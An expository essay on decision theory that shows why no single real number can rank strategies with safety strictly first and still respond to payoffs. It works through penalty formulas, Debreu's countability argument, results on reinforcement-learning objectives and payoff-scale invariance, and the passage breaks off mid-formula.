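# Why no single number can rank strategies by safety first and still respond to ordinary payoffs

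## Evaluating a strategy by safety and by payoff

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options with uncertain results. Game theory extends it to several agents whose choices affect one another. In both fields, an agent chooses a strategy, which is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that may arise. A strategy may leave some of those choices to a random draw. Researchers who work on sequential decisions call a strategy a policy.

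Many strategies risk a failure that the agent cannot undo, such as a firm's bankruptcy or a reactor meltdown. Two numbers describe such a strategy. Its safety level (s) is the probability that the failure does not happen. Its performance (u) is the expected ordinary payoff, such as profit, given that it does not.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives an example of splitting an uncertain prospect in this way. The unsafe outcome has probability 1/3, outcome x has 1/2 and outcome y has 1/6, so the safety level s is 2/3. Since x is three times as likely as y, their probabilities given a safe outcome are 3/4 and 1/4. If x pays 8 and y pays 4, performance is 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 4 = 7. The chance of the unsafe outcome does not lower performance, because s already accounts for it.

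Kirk (2026), in *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, describes safety in more detail by listing the probability of surviving past the first period, past the second, and so on indefinitely. Kirk compares these lists starting with the earliest period, so survival chances of 0.99 and then 0.50 rank above 0.98 and then 0.97. Not everyone who cares about survival would accept that ranking. The single number s, the probability that failure never happens, avoids this complication and is enough to show the difficulty.

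### Two demands on a ranking

Safety priority is the requirement that a strictly safer strategy always ranks higher, whatever the payoffs. Official language often comes close to this. The U.S. Code (2023) requires the Secretary of Transportation to consider, among other matters, "assigning and maintaining safety as the highest priority in air commerce". *Safety Culture*, a definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), makes protection and safety "an overriding priority", though it adds that they should receive the attention "warranted by their significance". Neither text settles whether a one-in-a-billion gain in safety outranks every possible saving, but under safety priority it always does.

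The economist A. D. Roy proposed a strict rule of this kind, the safety-first criterion, for investors in 1952. According to *Comment* (2009), a journal note on the principle, Roy's investor aims at economic survival and picks the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster, whereas the investor in Harry Markowitz's rival theory maximises expected utility. Taken alone, Roy's criterion ranks two equally safe portfolios as equal even if one earns twice as much as the other.

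When two strategies are equally safe, most people would want the one with the higher payoff to rank higher. Payoff sensitivity is the requirement that performance affect how equally safe strategies are ranked. Kirk's formal version requires only that at least one pair of equally safe strategies get different scores because their performance differs. A stronger version requires the better performer to score higher among equally safe strategies, whatever their safety level.

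A simple ranking called the lexicographic order meets both demands, even with the stronger version of the second. Named for the way a dictionary sorts words, it compares strategies by s first and uses u only when they are exactly tied on s. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate it with an agent moving across a small grid. From one square, the route to a high reward is the more dangerous one, so the agent avoids it. From another square, both routes are equally safe, so the agent heads for the larger reward.

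The running example has three strategies, each with a safety level s and a performance u. Strategy A has s = 0.999 and u = 5. Strategy B is a little less safe but performs twice as well, with s = 0.99 and u = 10. Strategy C is exactly as safe as A and performs somewhat better, with s = 0.999 and u = 7. Under safety priority, A and C rank above B. Because A and C are equally safe, payoff sensitivity determines their order, and C ranks above A. The full ranking is C, then A, then B.

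### From a ranking to a number

A single score for each strategy is often more convenient than a rule for comparing pairs, because an optimiser needs something to maximise and an analyst may want to sort a long list of plans. An evaluation (V) is a function that gives each strategy a real number, with better strategies getting higher numbers. Combining several criteria into one number like this is called scalarisation.

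An evaluation only has to reproduce the ranking. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for C, A and B do so, and so do scores of 900, 2 and −5. If V reproduces a ranking, so does any strictly increasing transformation of V, such as its cube or its exponential. The sizes of the gaps between scores therefore carry no information. Economists call such scores ordinal.

Any finite list of strategies, such as A, B and C, can be given ordinal scores that put safety first and still respond to payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) includes the standard theorem that a ranking over a finite set of options has a numerical representation exactly when it is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if it covers every pair of options, and transitive if X is at least as good as Z whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z. The lexicographic order has both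 properties. To assign the scores, though, one has to sort the strategies first and then write down their positions. An analyst would like a formula that calculates the score of any new strategy directly from s and u.

### Expected utility

The usual formula comes from expected utility theory, which represents each strategy as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. If outcome x_i has probability p_i and utility u(x_i), the expected utility of the lottery is the sum of the products p_i·u(x_i). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of $100, a 30 per cent chance of $300 and a 20 per cent chance of $200. If utility equals the dollar amount, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180.

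Averaging utilities makes sense only if the distances between them are meaningful, as well as their order. Suppose that two options have utilities 2 and 4 and two others have 0 and 5. A fair coin toss between the first two averages 3, and a toss between the others averages 2.5, so the first toss ranks higher. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four options unchanged, but the second toss then averages 5 and ranks above the first.

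John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s where such distances can come from. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries and imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one better or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the agent finds the first at least as good as the third.
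- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: for any three lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the preferences. The function is unique up to a positive affine change, so u can be replaced only by au + b, with a positive. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. The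 second scale is four times the first plus one, much as Fahrenheit is a rescaled and shifted Celsius.

Cubing the final scores of strategies does no harm, because only their order matters. But cubing the utilities of outcomes before averaging can change which lottery has the higher average, so it isn't allowed.

Continuity is the axiom that bears most directly on safety. It implies that however bad an outcome is, the agent would risk it for even a modest gain if its probability were low enough. Many people reject this, saying they would not accept any chance of death to gain $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a minuscule chance of death. This is a good reply to the claim that people actually give safety strict priority. It is weaker against the view that they ought to, or that strict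 priority applies only to catastrophes much larger than a single death.

### Putting a price on failure

To apply expected utility to the running example, give the catastrophe a utility of −M, where M is a finite failure penalty. A strategy avoids failure with probability s and then earns u on average. With probability 1 − s it fails and loses M. Its expected utility is

V = s·u − (1 − s)·M.

This is a weighted sum, with the probabilities as weights, and M expresses how bad failure is in units of ordinary payoff. Strategy A scores 4.995 − 0.001M, B scores 9.9 − 0.01M and C scores 6.993 − 0.001M. C beats A at every value of M, so payoff sensitivity holds. Safety priority depends on M. A beats B only when 0.009M is greater than 4.905, which requires M to exceed 545. Below that value, B's higher payoff gives it the higher score even though it is more dangerous.

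A large penalty, M = 1000, puts the three strategies in the right order, with C at 5.993, A at 3.995 and B at −0.1. But the formula again fails to put safety first when a fourth strategy, D, becomes available. D pays 10, like B, and is almost as safe as A, with s = 0.9989. At M = 1000 it scores 8.889, which places it above both A and C, even though it is less safe than either.

| Strategy | s | u | V at M = 500 | V at M = 1000 | V at M = 50,000 |
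|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 5 | 4.495 | 3.995 | −45.005 |
| B | 0.99 | 10 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −490.1 |
| C | 0.999 | 7 | 6.493 | 5.993 | −43.007 |
| D | 0.9989 | 10 | 9.439 | 8.889 | −45.011 |

Any finite M sets an exchange rate between safety and performance, so a large enough gain in performance can make up for a given loss of safety. At M = 1000, a strategy with D's safety level ties with A once its performance reaches about 5.10. An extra payoff of about 0.10 is therefore enough to offset the loss of one ten-thousandth of safety, and D offers about 5 more than A. Raising M gives safety more weight. A overtakes D when M passes 49,940, and at M = 50,000 all four strategies are in the correct safety-first order, though A leads D by only 0.006. A fifth strategy with a payoff of 10 and a safety level below A's, but closer to it than D's, would again rank above A.

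Shakerinava and colleagues show the same behaviour in a path-planning problem, where an agent must reach a target and part of the ground is unsafe. Minimising path length plus a weighted penalty for risk gives a path that cuts through the unsafe region, while the lexicographic rule gives a longer path that avoids it.

Tuning the weights can also go badly in practice. *LexiSafe* (2026) reports experiments on agents that learn a policy from recorded data. In one experiment, the baseline method subtracted weighted penalties for crashes and for speed from the reward. The experimenters tried a range of weights on crashes, and none gave a satisfactory policy, while training that took the criteria in order of priority followed the order they had chosen. This result is suggestive, but it covers only one learning algorithm and a limited set of weights, and the problem may come partly from the training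 rather than the weighted sum.

A ranking that combines safety priority with payoff sensitivity violates the continuity axiom. Suppose it ranks a certain payoff of 10 above a certain payoff of 5, and both above certain catastrophe. Continuity then requires some mixture of the sure 10 and the catastrophe to be exactly as good as the sure 5. But any mixture with some chance of catastrophe is less safe than the sure 5 and ranks below it, and the only mixture without that chance is the sure 10, which ranks above it. Shakerinava and colleagues use this argument to show that an outcome with absolute priority violates continuity. With M = 1000, by contrast, the formula scores the gamble and the sure 5 equally when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.5 per cent, and scores the gamble higher when the chance is lower.

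So no real-valued expected utility can meet both demands once such mixtures are allowed, and adjusting M does not solve the problem in general. But an evaluation need not be an expected utility. It might curve sharply where safety is high, jump from one safety level to the next, or combine s and u by some other rule. Since only the order of the scores matters, there are many ways to assign them. The remaining question is whether the problem lies in the weighted sum or in using a single number at all.

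## Why the real numbers cannot carry the priority

When safety can take every value in some range, no real-valued evaluation can put safety first and also respond to performance at every safety level, whether it is a weighted sum, a sharply curved function or a function with any number of jumps. The economist Gerard Debreu published the argument in 1954, in a paper on when a preference ordering has a numerical representation. *Decision Processes* (Suppes 1955), a review of the book that contained the paper, mentions the key example, the lexicographic order of the points of a plane, which is complete but has no numerical representation.

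The result was slow to spread. Thirty-five years later, Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks still had the conditions wrong. Fama and Miller, for example, had asserted that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function over bundles of goods. These conditions are enough for a finite set of options, but not always for an infinite one, even with only one good. Suppose someone ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value and puts the positive number above the negative one when two are tied. That ranking is complete and transitive, but Debreu's argument shows that it has no numerical representation.

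### Counting the safety levels

The argument compares two sizes of infinity. A set is countable if its members fit into a list, finite or endless, in which each member has a definite position. The rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are countable. Those between 0 and 1 fit into the list 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, in order of denominator. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are not countable. Given any list of them in decimal form, we can construct a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first entry, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second entry, and so on, using only digits from 1 to 8. The new number is between 0 and 1 but is not on the list. The real numbers in any other range, however short, are also uncountable.

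Let V be an evaluation that obeys safety priority. Say that performance matters at a safety level if V gives different scores to two attainable strategies at that level because their performance differs. The proof assumes nothing else about V.

1. Pick a safety level s at which performance matters, and two strategies at that level with different scores. Call the lower score l(s) and the higher one h(s). These two numbers are the ends of an interval on the real line.
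2. Pick any safer level t at which performance also matters, and two strategies there in the same way. Under safety priority, both strategies at t score higher than both strategies at s, so l(t) > h(s). The interval for t lies entirely above the interval for s.
3. Every interval of real numbers contains a rational number. Choose one between l(s) and h(s) and call it q(s). Do the same at every other level where performance matters. When t is safer than s, q(s) < h(s) < l(t) < q(t), so no two levels share a rational number.
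4. There are only countably many rational numbers. Since each level at which performance matters has one of its own, there are only countably many such levels.

If the attainable safety levels fill the range from 0.99 to 0.999, there are uncountably many of them, and V can depend on performance at only countably many. So no V can reproduce the lexicographic order when two or more performances are attainable at each level.

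The same bound follows from the limited room on the number line. Suppose a strategy with s = 0.99 scores 0 and a strategy with s = 0.999 scores 1. The intervals for all the levels in between must fit side by side between 0 and 1. At most 10 of them can be at least 0.1 wide, at most 1,000 can be at least 0.001 wide, and so on. Every interval has positive width, so it belongs to one of this sequence of finite groups, and there can be only countably many intervals in total. Stretching the scale to run from 0 to a billion allows more intervals in each group, but each group is still finite.

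Step 1 assumes little about V. It does not require better performance to raise the score, so an evaluation that rewarded high payoffs at some safety levels and penalised them at others would face the same bound. Banerjee's *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (2018) generalises Debreu's argument in this direction, allowing the two criteria to be almost any functions of the options. In one example, a car buyer first compares cars on a mix of safety and mileage, then breaks ties by mileage alone. The proof requires uncountably many levels of the first criterion, each containing options that differ on the second.

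Banerjee also gives examples in which a condition fails and a numerical score exists. If the first criterion is the same for every option, the second criterion can serve as the score. If options that tie on the first criterion never differ on the second, the first can serve as the score. For safety and payoffs, the difficulty therefore arises only when there are many safety levels and strategies at each level differ in payoff.

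### How much room the bound leaves

Countably many levels can still be a lot. An evaluation that uses them gives each level a width on the number line and lets performance choose the position within it. The running example needs three levels. Give s = 0.99 a width of 1/4, s = 0.9989 a width of 1/8 and s = 0.999 a width of 1/2. For payoffs of zero or more, let a strategy's score be

V = (total width of all lower levels) + (width of its own level) × u/(1 + u).

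The fraction u/(1 + u) rises with u but never reaches 1, so no payoff can push a strategy out of its own interval. B scores 1/4 × 10/11, or about 0.227. D scores 1/4 + 1/8 × 10/11, or about 0.364. A scores about 0.792 and C about 0.813. The order is C, A, D, B, as the lexicographic rule requires. Even with a payoff of a trillion, B would score below 0.25, whereas D overtook A under the penalty formula at M = 1000.

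This method extends to every rational safety level. We list these levels and give them widths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. A strategy whose safety level is irrational scores the total width of the listed levels below it. Because a rational level lies between any two different safety levels, the safer strategy always scores strictly higher. Performance affects the score at every rational level and at no other, so the bound of countably many levels is the best possible.

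The counting argument does not rule out Kirk's weak version of payoff sensitivity, which requires only one pair of equally safe strategies with different scores.

Every safety estimate anyone writes down is a finite decimal, and hence rational, so a single real number can rank written estimates by safety first and still respond to payoffs. But if 0.999 has a width of 1/2, the score jumps by at least 1/2 as safety passes from just below 0.999 to just above it, however small the change. The size of each jump depends on the level's place in an arbitrary list, and the hundredth level has a width of less than one part in 10³⁰. An analyst who wanted to use the countable exception would do better to work with a few safety bands, each treating a range of levels as equal.

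### Continuous evaluations

Most formulas in use, including the penalty formula, are continuous, meaning that a small change in s and u produces only a small change in the score. For continuous evaluations, a much shorter argument gives a stronger result, and this result does rule out Kirk's version of payoff sensitivity in the usual cases.

In the running example, strategies A and C both have s = 0.999, but A has u = 5 and C has u = 7. Suppose strategies with u = 5 and safety levels of 0.9991, 0.99901, 0.999001 and so on are also attainable. Each is safer than C, so under safety priority each scores higher than C. Their safety levels approach 0.999, so if V is continuous, their scores approach V(A). Since these scores are all greater than V(C), their limit cannot be below V(C), so V(A) ≥ V(C).

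That already contradicts ranking C above A. To show that the two scores are equal, we repeat the argument with strategies that have the same safety levels but u = 7. Each is safer than A, and their scores approach the score of C, so V(C) ≥ V(A). Hence V(A) = V(C), and the difference between payoffs of 5 and 7 has no effect.

In general, let u₁ and u₂ be two performances attainable at safety level s. Suppose that there are attainable combinations (sₙ, wₙ) with every sₙ greater than s, with sₙ approaching s and wₙ approaching u₁. Safety priority gives

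V(sₙ, wₙ) > V(s, u₂) for every n,

and continuity then gives V(s, u₁) ≥ V(s, u₂). In the limit the strict inequality becomes a weak one. If u₂ can be approached in the same way, the reverse inequality holds as well, and the two scores are equal.

The argument assumes that, for each performance available at safety level s, there are slightly safer strategies that perform almost the same. It would work equally well with slightly less safe strategies, with the inequalities reversed. The assumption holds at every safety level if any safety level in a range can be combined with any performance in a range. It can fail when safety and payoff rise together. Suppose that every strategy safer than 0.999 earned exactly 7 and every less safe one earned exactly 5. Then V = s + u would be continuous, would put safety first and would rank C above A, but safety and payoff would not conflict.

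Under the assumption, a continuous evaluation that obeys safety priority can respond to performance only at an isolated safety level, meaning one with a gap on either side that contains no attainable levels. If the attainable levels were 0.99 and everything from 0.995 to 0.999, performance could matter only at 0.99. If they included everything from 0.99 to 0.999, V would have to depend on s alone.

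The two arguments support different conclusions. Suppose the attainable strategies had only rational safety levels, with any performance from 0 to 10 at each level. The discontinuous evaluation with widths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would then reproduce the full lexicographic order. No continuous evaluation could do this, because other rational levels come arbitrarily close to each one. When the attainable levels fill a range, no evaluation, continuous or not, reproduces the order.

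No real-valued function, continuous or not, represents lexicographic preferences over the plane, but writers sometimes state only the weaker result that no continuous function does. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) states the weaker result correctly, but adds that "every representing function must exhibit a jump discontinuity along vertical lines". This is only vacuously true, because no representing function exists, and a reader could easily conclude that a function with enough jumps would work.

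### Randomising brings the continuum back

Many decision problems offer only a finite number of unmixed strategies, meaning strategies that leave nothing to a random draw. Scores for these always exist, even if the list is endless. Dean's lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* give the usual proof, which goes down the list and gives each new strategy a number that fits with those already assigned. If the new strategy ranks between two earlier ones, there is always an unused number between theirs.

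Randomising changes this. Three strategies are enough: two equally safe ones with different payoffs, and a less safe one. A, C and B fit that description. Suppose that the agent plays B with probability r and divides the remaining probability between A and C in any proportion. The safety level of the mixture is

s = 0.999 − 0.009r,

which takes every value from 0.99 to 0.999 as r goes from 1 to 0. The division between A and C has no effect on safety but does affect performance.

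| Probability of B (r) | Safety level (s) | Lowest performance (rest on A) | Highest performance (rest on C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9981 | 5.50 | 7.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.9945 | 7.49 | 8.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.9909 | 9.50 | 9.70 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 |

For example, when r = 0.5 and the rest of the probability is on A, the expected payoff from surviving outcomes is 0.5 × 0.999 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 10 = 7.4475. Dividing by the safety level of 0.9945 gives a performance of about 7.49.

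Every safety level above 0.99 in this range now has an interval of performances, so both arguments apply. The scores 3, 2 and 1 work for C, A and B by themselves, but no set of real numbers reproduces the lexicographic order for all their mixtures. A continuous evaluation of the mixtures has to ignore performance, because a slight change in r moves the safety level a little while barely affecting performance.

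Both arguments depend on how finely the agent can randomise. Neither applies to an agent who can toss a fair coin at most ten times, because that agent has only finitely many mixtures. If the agent can toss the coin any finite number of times, the available probabilities are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. There are countably many of those mixtures, so Dean's method gives them all scores. But their safety levels come arbitrarily close to one another, so the scores cannot be continuous. The full result applies only if the agent can set r to any real number.

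A continuum of safety levels can also arise without randomising. For example, a firm might be free to hold any amount of cash in reserve, which determines its risk of bankruptcy, and also to choose between two equally risky projects with different returns. Each safety level in the continuum again comes with two levels of performance.

### The result for policies

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves the counting result for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards. The paper compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. One of the 17 allows any function from policies to real numbers, even one that gives different scores to two policies that differ only in situations the agent never reaches. An appendix proves that there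 are lexicographic rankings of policies that no such function expresses.

The proof uses an environment with three states. The agent chooses between two actions in the first state and again in the second. Either action leads to the next state, and nothing more happens in the third. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for a particular action in the first state, and another gives a reward of 1 for a particular action in the second. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. If a policy takes the first rewarded action with probability p and the second with probability r, its expected rewards under the two functions are p and 0.99r.

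The ranking compares policies by p and uses r only to break ties. If the first rewarded action is the safe one, p represents safety and r determines performance. Subramani and colleagues suppose that some function J from policies to real numbers expresses this ranking. Policies with the same p and r tie, so J can depend only on those two numbers. For each p, the scores span an interval as r goes from 0 to 1, and the intervals for different values of p do not overlap. Choosing a rational number in each interval would therefore match every real number from 0 to 1 with a different rational number, which is impossible.

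The proof does not depend on the details of this tiny environment. Subramani and colleagues note that it works wherever uncountably many values of the first expected reward each allow at least two values of the second. This condition is easy to meet when policies can randomise. The policies they study choose an action from the current state alone. If those policies could not randomise, an environment with finitely many states and actions would have finitely many of them, and numerical scores could rank them in the required order.

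Their comparison also shows why the stronger conclusion matters. The standard objective in reinforcement learning is the expected sum of rewards, where each reward depends only on the latest step and later rewards count for less. A policy's value under this objective is continuous in the policy's probabilities, so the continuity argument already rules out a strict priority that leaves performance any role. Other objectives are discontinuous, such as one that scores a policy by the probability that a logical statement about the whole run is true. Suppose the statement is "the agent eventually presses the button". An agent that never presses it scores 0, but an agent that presses it with a probability of one in a million at every step will almost surely press it eventually, so it scores 1. The counting argument still applies to objectives like this one, which the continuity argument does not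 cover.

One can reasonably object to judging objectives by the whole ranking, because an agent that only has to find the best policy needs only a score with its maximum in the right place. Among all mixtures of A, B and C, for instance, C is lexicographically best and also scores highest under the penalty formula with M = 1000. Subramani and colleagues reply that training an agent to find the best policy is sometimes infeasible in practice, and that an objective with the right ranking is then more likely to guide learning well. The strength of this practical reason depends on how far training falls short of the best policy. For a small problem that an algorithm can solve exactly, a score that picks out the best strategy may be enough, though the same score may pick the wrong one when the set of available strategies changes.

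### A yes-or-no criterion

Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, found the same obstacle in games without probabilities, where players move a token around a finite graph forever. In one example, a player cares most about the long-run average payoff and breaks ties in favour of runs that reach some target position. They prove that no payoff function, which assigns a real number to each endless run of the game, can express these preferences.

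The proof needs a game in which every average from 0 to 1 is possible, both with and without a visit to the target. A player who can move freely between a position that pays 0 and one that pays 1 can achieve any such average, and a single detour to the target does not affect a long-run average. For each average x, a payoff function would have to assign a higher number to a run that reaches the target than to one that does not, with a rational number between the two. Different averages would need different rational numbers, but there are more averages than rational numbers. Le Roux and Pauly also observe that these preferences violate the continuity axiom. That violation alone would rule out only expected utility, whereas the counting proof rules out every payoff function.

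Reversing the order of the two criteria removes the problem. If reaching the target came first and the average payoff only broke ties, the first criterion would have just two levels, and a suitable score would be the average payoff, plus 2 for any run that reaches the target. A strict priority for avoiding failure is also easy to express when each option either certainly fails or certainly does not. The difficulty arises when the ranking has to compare probabilities of failure.

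Le Roux and Pauly's player and the agent with three states also differ in why real numbers cannot represent their rankings. Giarlotta, writing on lexicographic products, cites a test that Fleischer published in 1961. A ranking without ties has a real-valued representation if and only if it has at most countably many jumps and is separable. A jump is a pair of options with nothing ranked between them. A ranking is separable if some countable set of options includes one between any two options that do not form a jump.

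Le Roux and Pauly's game has only two outcomes on the second criterion, so its ranking is separable but has uncountably many jumps, one at every average payoff. The mixtures of A, B and C have a continuous range of performances at each safety level. Their ranking has no jumps within a level, but a separating set would need at least one strategy from each of uncountably many levels, so it is not separable. Both failures are specific to the real numbers. Larger number systems can represent these rankings, and Rizza gives utility functions for the lexicographic plane with values in such systems.

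## What changing the units of payoff rules out

The first two arguments against a single number assume safety priority. A third derives it from the requirement that the ranking of strategies not depend on the scale used to measure payoffs. Together with continuity and a mild preference for safety, this requirement implies safety priority, but it also implies that performance has no effect on the ranking. How much the result proves depends on whether the scale of payoffs can change while the value of failure stays fixed.

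### Three ways to change the numbers

It is easy to confuse three kinds of invariance, because in each of them some numbers change and a ranking stays the same.

As before, an analyst can relabel the final scores with any increasing function. Every evaluation has this invariance, so it rules nothing out.

An analyst can also change the payoffs themselves, replacing each payoff x with ax + b, where a is positive. Switching from pounds to pence sets a = 100 and b = 0, and deducting a fixed fee of 20 sets a = 1 and b = −20. Averages change in the same way, so performance goes from u to au + b. If payoffs arrive every period and each period of delay multiplies a payoff by δ < 1, performance is still multiplied by a, but the added constant becomes b/(1 − δ), as Kirk notes. Payoff-scale invariance requires that no such change alter the ranking of strategies, including strategies with different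 safety levels.

The most drastic change replaces each payoff with an arbitrary increasing function of it, such as its square root or cube. This can reverse the order of expected payoffs. A fair-coin gamble between 0 and 10 has an expected payoff of 5, which beats a sure payoff of 4. After we take square roots, the gamble averages about 1.58 and loses to the sure payoff, which is now 2. Anyone who ranks equally safe strategies by expected payoff therefore can't require the ranking to stay the same under every increasing function of payoff. Kirk calls payoff-scale invariance "ordinal" only because it concerns the ranking of strategies and not the size of their scores. The sizes of the differences between payoffs must still be meaningful.

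If we instead take the square root after averaging, the performances of 4 and 5 become 2 and about 2.24, and the gamble still ranks higher. Applying an increasing function to the underlying payoffs can reverse the order of two performances, but applying it to the performances themselves never does.

### From a change of scale to safety priority

Suppose that V depends only on s and u, that the same formula applies whatever scale the payoffs are on, and that any performance is possible at any safety level in some range. Payoff-scale invariance then means that

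V(s, u) > V(t, w) exactly when V(s, au + b) > V(t, aw + b),

for every positive a and every b.

Suppose that V ranks A (s = 0.999, u = 5) above B (s = 0.99, u = 10). With a = 199,999 and b = −999,990, a payoff of 5 stays at 5 and a payoff of 10 becomes 1,000,000. By invariance, a strategy as safe as A with a payoff of 5 must also rank above one as safe as B with a payoff of 1,000,000. Suppose instead that V ranks B above A. With a = 0.0002 and b = 4.999, a payoff of 5 again stays at 5 and a payoff of 10 becomes 5.001. An extra payoff of 0.001 would then outweigh a tenfold increase in the probability of failure, from 0.001 to 0.01.

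The same trick works for any numbers. To carry two unequal performances u₁ and u₂ to any other two, v₁ and v₂, in the same order, set

a = (v₂ − v₁)/(u₂ − u₁) and b = v₁ − a·u₁.

Both differences have the same sign, so a is positive. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use an equivalent formula for people's utilities. For strategies, the formula means that a comparison between strategies at two given safety levels can depend only on whether the safer one performs better, equally well or worse, not on the size of the difference.

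Invariance to affine changes looks like a modest requirement, but it has strong consequences because it implies invariance to every increasing function of performance. This follows because a comparison of two strategies involves only two performances, and any increasing function has the same effect on two numbers as some affine change.

To make V favour safety, we also assume that V is continuous and that, of two strategies with equal performance, it ranks the safer one strictly higher. The second assumption is much weaker than safety priority because it applies only when performance is equal.

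1. At equal performance the safer strategy ranks higher, so V(0.999, 5) > V(0.99, 5).
2. Since V is continuous, the inequality survives a small enough increase in the riskier strategy's performance. For some small positive ε, V(0.999, 5) > V(0.99, 5 + ε).
3. An affine change can keep 5 fixed and carry 5 + ε to any number above 5. By invariance, V(0.999, 5) > V(0.99, w) for every w above 5, including B's 10 and the million.
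4. Starting from 5 − ε in place of 5 + ε gives the same inequality for every w below 5. This step is necessary because nothing so far implies that V rewards higher payoffs.
5. The numbers 5, 0.99 and 0.999 played no special part. The safer strategy always ranks higher, whatever the payoffs, which is safety priority.

A continuous V that satisfies safety priority cannot depend on performance when safety and performance vary freely, by the continuity argument of the previous section. So V is an increasing function of s alone. Roy's safety-first criterion is the only ranking that meets all the conditions, and A and C tie under it.

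### What each assumption contributes

Without continuity, the ranking could put payoffs first. Suppose someone ranks strategies by performance and uses safety only to break exact ties. Affine changes to payoffs don't alter this ranking, and it favours the safer of two strategies that perform equally well. Yet it ranks B above A, and would do so even if B's advantage were a hundredth of a penny. Payoff-scale invariance forces one criterion to override the other. Continuity makes safety the overriding criterion, because a payoff-first ranking switches abruptly from favouring the safer strategy at equal performance to favouring the riskier one after the slightest rise in its payoff.

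The lexicographic order with safety first also has payoff-scale invariance. So does an evaluation that gives each rational safety level its own interval on the number line, provided its formula for position within a level accepts negative payoffs. Neither is continuous. A discontinuous evaluation can therefore satisfy payoff-scale invariance, put safety first and respond to performance at countably many safety levels, but not at uncountably many.

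If we drop the preference for safety at equal performance, V = u meets the remaining conditions. It is continuous, and an affine change never affects its ranking, but it ignores safety.

The derivation also needs both parts of the affine change, the multiplier a and the shift b. With positive payoffs, multiplication doesn't change how V = s·u ranks the strategies. The scores are 4.995 for A and 9.9 for B, and multiplying payoffs by 1000 gives 4,995 and 9,900, so B still leads. Adding 1000 to each payoff instead gives A 1,003.995 and B 999.9, which reverses the order. For V = u − 1000(1 − s), a shift preserves the order because it changes both scores equally, but multiplication can reverse it. A scores 4 and B scores 0 with the original payoffs, while multiplying payoffs by 1000 gives A 4,999 and B 9,990.

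Both of these evaluations are continuous, favour safety at equal performance and trade safety against payoffs. If the ranking only has to be the same in pounds and pence, we can use V = s·u, which amounts to valuing failure at exactly zero. To force safety priority, the zero point of the payoff scale must therefore be arbitrary, as well as its units.

### The penalty formula on a new scale

Under the penalty formula V = s·u − (1 − s)·M, the ranking can reverse when the ordinary payoffs are rescaled but the value of failure is not. At M = 1000, failure has the value −1000, and A beats B by 3.995 to −0.1. If the ordinary payoffs are multiplied by 1000 and the value of failure stays the same, A scores 0.999 × 5,000 − 1 = 4,994 and B scores 0.99 × 10,000 − 10 = 9,890, so B wins. If the value of failure is also multiplied by 1000, to −1,000,000, A wins again, and both scores are exactly 1000 times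 the originals.

| Change | Performance of A | Performance of B | Value of failure | V(A) | V(B) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | −1,000 | 3.995 | −0.1 | A |
| Ordinary payoffs × 1000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | −1,000 | 4,994 | 9,890 | B |
| All values × 1000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | −1,000,000 | 3,995 | −100 | A |
| Ordinary payoffs − 500 | −495 | −490 | −1,000 | −495.505 | −495.1 | B |
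| All values − 500 | −495 | −490 | −1,500 | −496.005 | −500.1 | A |

A multiplier much smaller than 1000 is enough to put B ahead. If the value of failure stays fixed, multiplying ordinary payoffs by *a* has the same effect on the ranking as dividing M by *a*. A beats B only when M exceeds 545, so B comes out ahead for any multiplier above about 1.83.

When the values of all outcomes, including failure, change units together, the new score is aV + b and the ranking stays the same. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows this change because its utility function assigns a number to failure as well as to the other outcomes. No axiom of expected utility implies that the ranking should stay the same when the other values change and failure's value stays fixed. The derivation of safety priority requires this stronger invariance, which ordinary expected utility lacks.

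Other formulas contain an amount of payoff in a less obvious place. Consider

V = s + 0.001 × u/(1 + u),

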